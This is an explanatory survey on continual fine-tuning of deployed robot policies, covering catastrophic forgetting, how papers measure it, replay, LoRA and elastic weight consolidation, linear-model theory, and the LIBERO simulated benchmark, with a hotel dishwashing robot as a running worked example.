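# Continual fine-tuning of deployed robot policies: how repeated adaptation preserves or erodes earlier performance

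## Robot policies, repeated updates and the measurement of forgetting

A robot policy is a program that turns what a robot senses into movements. It repeatedly takes in camera images and joint positions, often with a written instruction such as "hang the cup on the rack", and outputs the next movements of the arm and gripper. A learned policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, instead of rules written by an engineer. The weights are millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts.

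After a robot is deployed, its owner or manufacturer may want to train it further to teach it a new task or adjust it to a new room. But further training changes the same numbers that produced the old behaviour, so a robot that learns to hang cups may get worse at stacking bowls. Researchers call a large loss of this sort catastrophic forgetting, and they call the study of systems that learn one task after another continual (or lifelong) learning.

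A robot's behaviour can change without training. If the gripper misses an object, the next camera image may show the miss and the robot may try again without any change to its parameters. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), explains that new observations during execution change the next action, whereas training uses recorded experience to change the parameters behind all later actions. The survey adds that new parameters need validation before release.

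### How a policy acquires its first skills

One way to train a robot arm is to have it copy people. A person steers the arm through the task by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) supplied 50 such demonstrations for each task in *LIBERO*, a set of simulated tasks for robots that learn in sequence. Working with physical arms, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) recorded 500 for each one-armed task and 300 for each two-armed task in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* Training then compares the movement the network proposes at each recorded moment with the one the person made, and changes the network's parameters to shrink the difference. This method is called behavioural cloning, or usually supervised fine-tuning when the network has already had some training. The resulting policy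 can be no better than the recordings, and *Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2026) notes that such policies take over the flaws and gaps of their demonstrations.

In reinforcement learning, the robot learns from rewards instead of demonstrations. It attempts the task and receives a reward, often just 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training makes the movements from better attempts more likely. In on-policy reinforcement learning, every attempt comes from the current version of the policy, so each round of training needs new attempts. Off-policy methods also reuse stored attempts by earlier versions, which saves robot time. A person may have to judge the outcomes. *ACCRUE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports hardware experiments in which an operator marked the successes by hand. Developers often train a policy on demonstrations first and then with rewards.

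A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large robot policy built on a network that has already learned from images and text. Developers add a part that produces movements and train the combined model on recordings from many robots. Zhu and colleagues used π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, which has about 400 million parameters for processing images, 2 billion for language and 300 million for movement. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Huihan Liu, Changyeon Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two VLAs with much smaller policies, which have 15 to 26 million parameters in total. A VLA receives its task as an instruction, so one set of parameters can serve many tasks, and it sometimes succeeds at tasks it was not trained on.

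### Three updates to one robot

Gao and colleagues group the reasons for further training into changes in the task, the environment and the robot's body. Kim and colleagues point out that new parts and product variants keep arriving in assembly work. A new lamp or window changes every camera image. Gripper pads wear smooth, or a technician mounts a replacement camera a centimetre to the left, and the robot fails to grasp a cup it used to hold firmly.

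Suppose a hotel buys a single-arm robot for its dishwashing room, with a VLA as the factory policy. The hotel first wants the robot to stack bowls, so staff record demonstrations and a technician fine-tunes the factory policy on them, saving the result as version 1. When the hotel later wants it to hang cups on a rack, the technician starts from version 1, trains on the cup demonstrations alone and saves version 2. Version 3, for putting glasses into crates, is made from version 2 in the same way. Each saved version is a checkpoint, and the chain from the factory policy to version 3 is a lineage. *SAMBAR* (2026), which presents a method for retaining old skills, likewise uses the final parameters for each task as the starting point for the next. It also assumes that the model's pretraining data is unavailable, as it would be to the hotel.

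The hotel could instead have kept a separate policy for each task, so that later training could not change an earlier skill. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) includes one independent network per task among its comparisons, and Kim and colleagues similarly used a separate copy of their learner for each task. With this approach, storage grows with every task, and the system must know which policy to load. Practice with the glasses also cannot improve the handling of the cups.

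The technician could also go back to the factory policy each time and retrain it on everything recorded so far. That requires keeping all the recordings, and the total training grows quickly. If every task adds one unit of training, ten rounds of full retraining take 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units, compared with 10 for training on each task once. Zhu and colleagues call periodic retraining on the whole accumulated dataset "computationally prohibitive".

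### What the training procedure optimises

The common procedures differ in how much of one sum they minimise. Write $L_j(\theta)$ for the average mismatch between the demonstrations of task $j$ and the movements of a policy with parameters $\theta$. After $k$ tasks the owner would like

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} L_j(\theta).$$

Joint training minimises the whole sum, using data from all tasks. Sequential fine-tuning starts from the last checkpoint and minimises only the newest term, $L_k$, so the other terms can rise without affecting the optimisation.

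Researchers commonly treat joint training as the upper bound and sequential fine-tuning as the lower bound for other methods. These bounds are conventions, and the upper one depends on how long joint training runs. Zhu and colleagues trained jointly on five tasks for 24,000 steps, the same number they gave the method they compared with it. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) ran joint training on ten tasks for 40,000 steps but gave the sequential methods 10,000 steps per task.

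Experience replay keeps a sample of the old data and mixes it into training on the new task. This adds an estimate of the missing terms back to the sum. Zhu and colleagues drew each training batch from the store with probability $f_r$, usually 0.2, and from the new task otherwise, so on average they minimised $(1-f_r)L_k + f_r L_{\text{stored}}$. The old tasks shared a store fixed at a fifth of one task's recordings, so after five tasks it held 20 of the 500 recordings of each one-armed task. Huihan Liu and colleagues instead kept 1,000 moments from every task, roughly 15 to 20% of its data, so the store grew with each task, and they drew old and new data in equal parts. Claims that replay did or did not prevent forgetting are hard to interpret without these settings.

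Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the form that a change to the network can take. Most of the network's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes the original matrix $W_0$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and learns a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and $r = 32$, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In the experiments of Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, rank-32 corrections to a model of 7 billion parameters came to around 100 million.

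After training, a developer can permanently add $BA$ to $W_0$ and continue from the merged matrix. This changes the shared policy and can degrade old skills. Alternatively, the developer can keep a separate pair of matrices for each task and switch between them. Each pair is an adapter, a small trainable module attached to a frozen network. A set of adapters amounts to a separate policy per task but needs only a fraction of the storage. Because each task has its own adapter, this arrangement scored exactly zero on both forgetting and transfer to later tasks in Hu and colleagues' comparison.

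All these choices involve two properties that can conflict. Stability is the ability to keep old skills, and plasticity is the ability to learn new ones. A policy with fixed parameters, for example, is perfectly stable but cannot learn new skills.

### The formulas, worked on one table

Suppose the hotel tests every version on every task and records the percentage of attempts that succeed. Brackets mark scores from before training on a task began.

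| | Task 1: bowls | Task 2: cups | Task 3: glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory policy | (30) | (20) | (10) |
| After update 1 | 90 | (28) | (12) |
| After update 2 | 70 | 85 | (14) |
| After update 3 | 60 | 80 | 88 |

Let $S_{i,j}$ be the score on task $j$ after update $i$, and $T$ the number of tasks. The final average success is the mean of the bottom row:

$$\text{AVG} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} S_{T,j} = \frac{60+80+88}{3} = 76.$$

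Backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined for image classifiers, compares each old task's final score with its score right after its own training:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(S_{T,j}-S_{j,j}\right) = \frac{(60-90)+(80-85)}{2} = -17.5.$$

A positive value would mean that later training had improved performance on the old tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato equate catastrophic forgetting with large negative backward transfer, but give no numerical threshold for "large".

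Robotics papers more often report negative backward transfer (NBT), on which a positive value means forgetting. In the version from the LIBERO paper, the loss on task $k$ is an average over all later checkpoints:

$$\text{NBT}_k = \frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{m=k+1}^{T}\left(S_{k,k}-S_{m,k}\right).$$

For the bowls this gives (20 + 30)/2 = 25, and for the cups 5. The glasses have no later checkpoint, so the formula would divide by zero. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) set the last task's value to zero and divide by the total number of tasks, which gives the hotel's robot an NBT of (25 + 5 + 0)/3 = 10. Kim and colleagues leave the last task out and would report (25 + 5)/2 = 15. Hu and colleagues also use the name NBT, but their formula is backward transfer with the sign reversed, which would give the same robot 17.5.

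Including the last task in the average lowers measured forgetting by a third with three tasks, but by only a tenth with ten. The choice between using the final checkpoint and averaging over all later ones can matter at any sequence length. If the bowl task had scored 90, then 20, then 88, the final comparison would show a loss of 2 points, while the average loss over later checkpoints would be 36. The average would be more informative for the hotel because it reflects the summer when the robot was dropping bowls. Kim and colleagues report both measures. In one of their simulated runs, with only ten stored attempts per old task, the average loss over later checkpoints was 10.7 points and the final loss was 19.2.

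*Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* measures forgetting as the drop from a task's best earlier score. In this example the result is again 17.5, because both old tasks scored highest right after their own training. If the bowl task's score had risen to 95 after the second update, its loss would be 35 instead of 30.

Papers also report NBT in different units, so similar numbers can mean very different losses. Hu and colleagues use percentages, so their NBT of 0.3 for a VLA on one group of LIBERO tasks is a loss of 0.3 percentage points. Huihan Liu and colleagues use fractions, so their 0.299 for a small policy on tasks from the same group is a loss of about 30 percentage points.

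Forward transfer is meant to measure whether earlier training helps with later tasks, and its definitions vary even more. Du, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning*, use the term for the score on a task right after training on it, which actually measures plasticity. Two of the definitions need an additional baseline. The table below assumes that an untrained network scores zero on every task, and that policies trained from the factory version on one task alone score 80 on the cups and 90 on the glasses.

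| What "forward transfer" averages | Used by | Hotel robot |
|---|---|---|
| Score just before a task's training, minus an untrained network's score | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | 21 |
| Score just before a task's training, minus the starting policy's score | Hu and colleagues | 6 |
| Score right after a task's training, minus that of a policy trained on this task alone | Zhu and colleagues | 1.5 |
| Score right after a task's training | Du and colleagues | 87.7 |
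| Mean score at regular points during a task's training | Bo Liu and colleagues; Kim and colleagues | needs the learning curve |

The 21 is misleading for a VLA because it counts abilities that the factory policy already had as if the lineage had gained them. Hu and colleagues' version avoids this. Zhu and colleagues' version comes closest to answering an owner's question of whether learning the earlier tasks helped or hindered the robot in learning the new one.

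### What a forgetting score can hide

A policy that scores 10 on every task after every update has an NBT of zero. Something similar happened when Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small network of 12 million parameters on five simulated tasks in sequence. Its NBT was 11.4, compared with 78.7 for a VLA that learned the same tasks from demonstrations, but its final average success was 13.1%, less than half the VLA's 29.9%. The small network's NBT and final success imply that its first four tasks averaged at most 28% right after their own training, although it had started at 66.8% across all five. NBT excludes most of this decline because it counts only changes that come after a task's own training.

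In a milder example from Huihan Liu and colleagues, a VLA trained from scratch had a slightly better NBT than the pretrained one (−0.039 against −0.032) but a much lower success rate (66% against 86%), averaged over three groups of tasks. They also describe the opposite distortion, in which a policy that falls from 90% to 0 adds 0.90 to the NBT and one that falls from 40% to 0 adds only 0.40, though both have forgotten the task completely. They correct for this by dividing each loss by the starting success rate, so that complete forgetting always counts as 1. On that scale, the hotel's robot lost 28% of its skill with bowls and 6% of its skill with cups.

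A forgetting score therefore needs to be reported with a success rate, and the reader has to know whether that rate was measured when each task was learned or at the end of training. Hu and colleagues report the final average. Huihan Liu and colleagues list an average success of 96% and an NBT of 0.752 for one VLA under sequential fine-tuning. A policy that loses an average of 75 points over the later checkpoints cannot end at 96%, so the 96% evidently describes success on each task when it was learned.

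Small differences between scores may be due to chance. With 100 attempts per test, chance alone could produce the fall on the cups from 85 to 80. In Kim and colleagues' hardware tests, which have 20 attempts each, a single success or failure changes the score by 5 points. The way versions of a policy are selected also slightly biases results towards finding forgetting. Bo Liu and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues in simulation, test a policy at intervals during training on a task and keep the version with the best score. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so a later test would tend to give a somewhat lower score even if the policy had forgotten nothing.

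The table includes only the tasks in the training sequence. If the factory policy could open drawers but nobody trained the robot on them after delivery, the formulas above would not detect the loss of that skill. Hu and colleagues therefore add the success rate on held-out tasks, which are not part of the sequence. Measured forgetting also depends on the test conditions. Scores usually come from in-distribution tests, which resemble the training data. Out-of-distribution tests change something, such as the lighting or the camera position, and Ruiz and colleagues compute NBT separately for the two.

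Finally, a score need not be a success rate. Zhu and colleagues award partial credit because a yes-or-no score cannot distinguish a near miss from a robot that never found the object. Their bowl-stacking task has four steps: approach the bowl, lift it, carry it above the second bowl, and release it so that it stays there. A robot that completes three steps and then drops the bowl scores 75 out of 100, even though it has failed the task. Leaving aside small deductions for clumsiness, an average of 75 on this task is compatible with any success rate from 0 to 75%, and a fall from 100 to 75 could mean that every attempt now fails. Zhu and colleagues report a backward transfer of −81.0 for sequential fine-tuning on their one-armed tasks. This is close to the loss of 78.7 that Hu and colleagues report for a VLA trained on demonstrations, but Hu and colleagues' figure measures completed tasks rather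 than completed steps.

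## Theory: why learning a new task changes performance on old ones

Forgetting occurs even in a program with only two weights. Given an input $x = (x_1, x_2)$, a program with weights $w = (w_1, w_2)$ outputs $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Task A has one input, $a = (1, 0)$, with the correct output 1. The weights (1, 0) solve it. Task B has one input, $b = (0.8, 0.6)$, with the correct output 0, but the current weights give 0.8.

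Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For task B that direction always lies along $b$, so training on B alone subtracts multiples of $b$ until the error is gone:

$$(1,\,0) - 0.8 \times (0.8,\,0.6) = (0.36,\,-0.48).$$

The output on B is now 0, but the output on A has fallen from 1 to 0.36. This loss was avoidable. The weights (1, −1.33) solve both tasks, but training on B stopped at the nearest weights that solve B.

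When training removes an error of size $e$ on $b$, the output on $a$ changes by

$$-e\,\frac{a \cdot b}{b \cdot b}.$$

The product $a \cdot b$ measures how much the two inputs overlap. Here it is 0.8, so A's output falls by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If B's input had been (0, 1), at right angles to A's, the overlap would have been zero, and training would have changed only the second weight, which A does not use. Overlap can also help A if its output started too high, because the same update would then bring it closer to 1. In a deep network, the effect depends on the overlap between the internal signals that the inputs produce. Two tasks at the same table with the same gripper probably share many of those signals, and may differ mainly in the written instruction.

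With experience replay, whenever a training step for B lowers A's output below 1, training on the stored example from A raises it again, so training settles only at (1, −1.33). Any mixture of old and new data leads there, and the proportions affect only the speed. This requires that a solution to both tasks exists and that the stored data cover everything the old task needs, neither of which is guaranteed for a real robot. One stored input covers all of task A in this example, but 20 recordings kept from a robot's original 500 might omit an awkward cup position.

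*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a large network with enough capacity can learn new data without changing its predictions on old data, provided that the old data stay in the loss. In a small experiment, replaying data generated by the model itself eliminated forgetting. Task order may still matter when all the old data remain available. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026), a theoretical analysis of that case, concludes that learning the tasks with the strongest signal first can help prevent forgetting.

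### From a wrong output to a failed attempt

A robot policy acts in a closed loop, unlike the two-weight program, which gives one answer to each input and then stops. Each movement the robot makes changes what its camera sees next. If an update shifts the approach to a bowl by a centimetre, the next image may differ from every image in the demonstrations. The policy's output is less reliable on such an image, so the following image may differ even more.

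Suppose stacking a bowl takes 300 movements and the robot cannot recover from a serious error. If the chance of such an error is 0.1% per movement, the robot succeeds in 74% of attempts ($0.999^{300}$). At 1% per movement, it succeeds in 5%. An update that hardly changes the average error on recorded images could therefore ruin the task. But a policy that can detect a miss and retry might make the same errors with no visible drop in success. Most of the theory below concerns average error on a fixed set of inputs, which does not determine the success rate.

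### Curvature and elastic weight consolidation

For a network with many weights, the damage to an old task depends on how steeply its loss rises around the old solution. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights after training on task A and $\Delta$ the change that later training makes. If $\theta^*$ is a minimum of A's loss, the slope there is zero, and for small changes

$$L_A(\theta^* + \Delta) \approx L_A(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta.$$

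The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss, which describe its curvature. In the two-weight example, with half the squared error as the loss, $H$ has a 1 in the first weight's diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. The change (−0.64, −0.48) raises A's loss by ½ × 0.64² ≈ 0.20. All of this increase comes from the first weight, because changing the second doesn't affect A's loss.

For a model with 3 billion weights, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss would have nine billion billion entries. Researchers therefore use the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. The entry $F_i$ for a single weight is the average squared derivative of the log-probability with respect to that weight. Near a minimum, the Fisher matrix matches the curvature of the loss but requires only first derivatives, which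 training already computes.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used it to build a protective method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). While the network learns task B, EWC minimises

$$L_B(\theta^* + \Delta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\Delta_i^2,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in weight $i$ since the end of training on task A. Each weight is in effect on a spring that pulls it back to its old value. The spring is stiff where $F_i$ is large, and $\lambda$ sets the overall importance of the old task. The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. Task A's data leave some settings of the weights more plausible than others, and this distribution becomes the starting belief for task B. Because nobody can compute the distribution exactly for a deep network, Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced it with a bell curve centred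 on the old weights, with a separate width for each weight.

In the two-weight example, EWC works perfectly because A's input involves only the first weight. EWC holds that weight at 1, leaves the second free and arrives at (1, −1.33). If A's input were (1, 1), its output would depend on the sum of the weights. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 would then leave the output unchanged, while raising both by 1 would change it by 2. EWC would penalize both changes equally, because it keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which omits interactions between weights.

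Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits whose pixels they scrambled differently for each task. With plain training, the network lost performance on earlier scramblings. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first task better but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, it learned the second task and retained the first. They also tested sets of ten Atari games, where human-level play on all ten earned the maximum score of 10. Plain training stayed below 1. EWC retained performance on several games but did not match ten separate networks, even though its network also had a few parameters specific to each game.

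They then investigated that shortfall by adding noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise confined to directions that the Fisher estimate marked as irrelevant should have had no effect, but it hurt the score as much as noise that EWC would have treated as tolerable rather than harmless. The estimate therefore understated the uncertainty about which weights were unimportant. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017) explains that this type of approximation tends to understate uncertainty when data are finite, so its quality depends on the sample size of each task. Huihan Liu and colleagues found that EWC reduced forgetting slightly at best in VLAs that learned from demonstrations.

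The expansion holds only near the old solution, and a long round of fine-tuning may move the weights far from it. It also has no term for improvement, because no change to the weights can lower an old loss that is already at its minimum. Positive backward transfer requires an old task that training had not fully optimised, or a test that differs from the training data. A robot's gripper may close during only a few of 300 recorded moments. Because $F_i$ is averaged over all of them, it can be small for weights that matter only then, even though the whole task depends on those weights. The penalty also does not cover the unfamiliar images that a slightly altered policy would encounter.

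### Proofs about sequences of tasks

For linear models there are exact results. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied the two-weight procedure with any number of weights, $d$, and any number of tasks. They assumed that one set of weights solves every task and that training on each task runs until its error is zero. Gradient descent then always ends at the nearest solution of the current task:

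$$w_t = \arg\min_w \lVert w - w_{t-1} \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad X_t w = y_t,$$

where $X_t$ contains the inputs of the task and $y_t$ the correct outputs. Geometrically, each round of training projects the weights onto the set of solutions for the current task.

A projection never moves the weights further from the joint solution. In the two-weight example, training on B reduced the distance to (1, −1.33) from 1.33 to 1.07, although A's output fell to 0.36. A policy can therefore forget an old task while its weights move closer to the joint solution.

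When a model learns two tasks in sequence, it is sure to keep its performance on the first, whatever the correct outputs are, only if every angle between the two sets of inputs is 0° or 90°. After one pass through both tasks, performance on the first can drop most when the angle is 45°. Nearly identical inputs cause little forgetting because a solution of moderate size that fits both tasks must give them nearly identical outputs, so after learning the first task the model has little error to correct on the second.

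If training alternates between A and B, A's output after successive rounds on B is 0.36, 0.59, and 0.74, reaching 0.99 after ten rounds, because its error shrinks by a factor of cos²θ = 0.64 each time. At an angle of 10°, the factor would be 0.97. Similar tasks therefore interfere little at first, but their interference takes longer to disappear. After ten cycles, the angle that causes the most interference is about 13°.

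In longer sequences, the amount of forgetting depends on the order of the tasks. Evron and colleagues measure forgetting as the average squared error on all tasks so far, scaled so that it cannot exceed 1. In the table, $k$ is the number of training rounds, $T$ is the number of different tasks, and $\bar r$ is the average number of independent inputs per task.

| Order of tasks | Worst-case forgetting after $k$ rounds |
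|---|---|
| Any order, each task once | approaches 1 as $k$ grows |
| Fixed cycle of three or more tasks | at least $T^2/(24ek)$ and at most $T^2/\sqrt{k}$, after more than $T$ cycles |
| Random, with repeats | falls in proportion to $1/k$ |
| Random, each task once | at most of the order of $1/\sqrt[4]{k}$ or $(d-\bar r)/k$, whichever is smaller |

In the worst case in the first row, each task closely resembles the one before it, so each round of training moves the weights only slightly closer to the joint solution. The small changes between tasks add up, and the last task is almost at right angles to most of the earlier ones. A camera mount that sags a little every week causes a similarly gradual drift, though the proof does not imply that real drift is anywhere near as harmful.

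The last row comes from Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), who proved in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* that random order can prevent catastrophic forgetting in long sequences even if no task returns. For random order with repeats, their bound that did not depend on the number of weights was also of order $1/\sqrt[4]{k}$. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, established the best possible rate, $1/k$, for a 1937 method that amounts to learning tasks of one example each. Gemini Deep Think supplied the key idea and ChatGPT Pro the proof. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, then obtained the same rate for linear tasks of any size. Ignoring constants, reducing forgetting to a tenth takes about ten rounds at the new rate and ten thousand at the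 old one.

These proofs are of limited use to the hotel. Its tasks arrive as the hotel needs them, not in random order, and five or ten updates are too few for a long-run rate to be very reassuring. The bounds cover the average over all tasks, so the robot could still fail completely at one of them. They also apply to errors on the training inputs, so even a small bound does not guarantee that the robot will complete any of its attempts.

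Linear results extend to very wide networks whose weights barely move during training, but not to deep networks in general. Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, analysed a class of deep networks under a weak penalty on changes to the weights. As in the linear case, training amounts to a series of projections onto sets of solutions, but these sets are now curved, and a projection can land where further repetition never leads to a joint solution. They constructed a four-parameter model that forgets catastrophically when trained on two tasks, although a joint solution exists. Under certain regularity conditions, training in cyclic or random order still leads to a joint solution if the weights start close enough to one. This could explain why pretraining helps, but the theorem does not establish whether a pretrained VLA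 starts close enough.

### Why learning from one's own attempts may preserve more

So far each task has had one correct output per input, but a robot can often succeed in several ways, some of which require smaller changes to the weights. Suppose that any output up to 0.5 were correct for task B. The nearest acceptable weights would be (0.76, −0.18), and A's output would fall to 0.76 instead of 0.36.

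Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find such nearby solutions. They compare the two training objectives, in which $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to output $y$ on input $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\beta}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[A(x,y) \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

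Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on outputs from a fixed source $\pi_\beta$, such as a human demonstrator, and raises their probability however unlikely they were before. Reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own outputs, and $A$ measures how much better an attempt did than others on the same input. An action the policy never tries has no influence on training, so reinforcement learning can only shift probability among actions the policy already takes.

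The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. For two distributions $p$ and $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence between two policies depends on their order. Shenfeld and colleagues write $\pi_0$ for the policy before fine-tuning and call $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \| \pi)$ the forward divergence and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_0)$ the reverse. Hu and colleagues, who apply the argument to VLAs, use "forward" for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_0)$, so the term alone does not show which divergence is meant.

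An invented example shows the difference between the two kinds of training. A policy grasps a cup from the left in 60% of attempts, grasps it from the right in 10%, and misses in the other 30%. Both grasps count as success, but every demonstration uses the right side. After training with either method, the policy misses only 1% of the time.

| Policy | Left | Right | Miss | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \Vert \pi)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_0)$ |
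|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Successful attempts reweighted | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Demonstrations copied | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 3.25 | 2.16 |

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, policy-gradient training converges to the successful policy with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_0)$. The proof assumes a single decision, a reward of 0 or 1, and a family of policies with a convenient geometric shape. They acknowledge that neural networks generally lack this shape. The proof also concerns the reverse KL divergence, whereas the forward KL divergence predicted forgetting slightly better in their experiments.

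They measured this in a small image classifier that had first learned to sort clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, with any even label counted as correct for an even digit. They then trained it further on the digits alone and tested it on the clothing. The forward KL divergence, computed only on digit images, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.93 for the reverse divergence and 0.58 for the size of the weight change weighted by Fisher information. The weaker fit of the Fisher-weighted measure suggests that the local approximation behind EWC loses much of its accuracy over a full round of fine-tuning. For language models, the KL divergence fit less closely (R² = 0.71).

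Two further tests with the classifier indicate that the training data matter more than the algorithm. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and supervised training on the outputs of a policy already trained by reinforcement learning caused about the same amount. On this account, demonstrations are harmful only to the extent that they differ from what the policy would have done. A separate comparison on science questions ruled out the explanation that reinforcement learning forgets less because it also learns from failed attempts. A version that learned only from its own successes retained about as much as the full method, while a method that used both good and bad examples from outside behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

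The main comparison covered three tasks for a 3-billion-parameter language model and one for a simulated robot. Shenfeld and colleagues trained many versions with different settings and compared how much old skill each method kept at the same level of new skill. The robot policy, a 7-billion-parameter VLA called OpenVLA, learned to pick up a can, and the old skill was opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement learning again preserved more of the old skill. However, the demonstrations came from another robot policy, RT-1, rather than from people, and the experiment involved one new task, not a series of updates. The R² values come from the classifier and the language models, so they do not establish how well the divergence predicts forgetting in robots.

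Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain why a shift measured on new inputs should disrupt old ones. The two-weight example partly explains this. For a given overlap, a smaller change in B's output means a smaller change in A's. A low divergence on cup images is therefore little evidence about bowls unless the overlap is known. Divergence also accumulates in a closed loop, where 0.01 per movement adds up to 3 over 300 movements, and the altered movements lead to images that the original measurement didn't cover. Hu and colleagues found that on-policy training alone was not enough to protect their VLAs, which also needed a large pretrained model and low-rank adaptation.

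### Size and low rank

Hu and colleagues argue that most updates to a large model barely affect what it learned in pretraining, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. Two such directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and about 0.00001 for 7 billion. Hu and colleagues' Fisher information measurements on one large and one small policy are consistent with this argument.

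Two tasks that use the same arm, table and objects are likely to need changes to some of the same features, so their gradients can overlap more than random directions would. The overlap between an update and the old skills also depends on how many dimensions those skills occupy. If they depend on a tenth of all directions, even a random update puts about a tenth of its squared length there, whether the model has a million weights or a billion.

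Experimental results on model size are also mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the supervised science task with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found the same trade-off between new and old skills at each size. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the VLA that lost 78.7 points after learning from demonstrations had 7 billion parameters. A joint solution is more likely to exist in a large model, but training on the new task alone may not find it, as in the two-weight example. *Forgetting in Language Models* lists dataset size and the learning rates of pretraining and fine-tuning as further influences on forgetting.

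The case for LoRA rests on the restricted form of its update. For an input $x$, the update changes a layer's output by $B(Ax)$, so the output stays the same whenever $Ax = 0$. With 4,096 input dimensions and rank 32, the inputs that meet this condition form a subspace of at least 4,064 dimensions.

But training chooses those 32 directions to suit the new task, and nothing steers them away from signals that the old tasks use. In the two-weight program, every possible update already has rank one, so a rank-one limit would change nothing, and A's output would still fall to 0.36. Repeated updates weaken the restriction further, since ten merged corrections of rank 32 can have a combined rank of 320. Hu and colleagues suspect that rank is not the main reason for LoRA's benefit, because a correction of rank 512 also caused little forgetting in their tests. They point instead to how evenly LoRA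 spreads the changes across layers. A limit on rank also does not limit the size of a change, so a correction along a single direction can still make the gripper close a moment too late and drop a bowl.

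## Simulated experiments with human demonstrations

Most of the evidence on robot policies that learn tasks in sequence from human demonstrations comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that Bo Liu and colleagues released in 2023. On these tasks, large pretrained policies forget almost nothing if training keeps mixing in a fifth of the old data. Without old data, they forget most of what they learned, about as badly as small policies did in 2023.

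### The LIBERO tasks

LIBERO has 130 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Bo Liu and colleagues based the task instructions on common activities in Ego4D, a large collection of videos of daily life. One instruction is "Open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". The simulator scores attempts automatically, counting each as a success once every condition in the task's goal holds. In this example, the drawer must be open and the bowl must be inside it.

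| Suite | Tasks | What differs between tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 10 | Where the right bowl stands (there are two identical ones) | Move the bowl beside the ramekin to the plate |
| LIBERO-Object | 10 | Which object the robot must move | Put the ketchup in the basket |
| LIBERO-Goal | 10 | What to do with the same objects in the same places | Put the wine bottle on the rack |
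| LIBERO-10, also called LIBERO-Long | 10 | Scenes, objects and goals, in longer tasks | Put a mug in the microwave and close it |
| LIBERO-90 | 90 | Scenes, objects and goals, in shorter tasks | Turn on the stove |

A policy learns the ten tasks of one suite in turn, and LIBERO-90 supplies data for pretraining. In the original experiments, Bo Liu and colleagues trained the policy on each task for 50 passes through its 50 demonstrations, testing it in 20 attempts after every fifth pass. They then tested the best version on all earlier tasks, with 20 attempts per task, before moving on to the next task. They ran each sequence three times with different random seeds.

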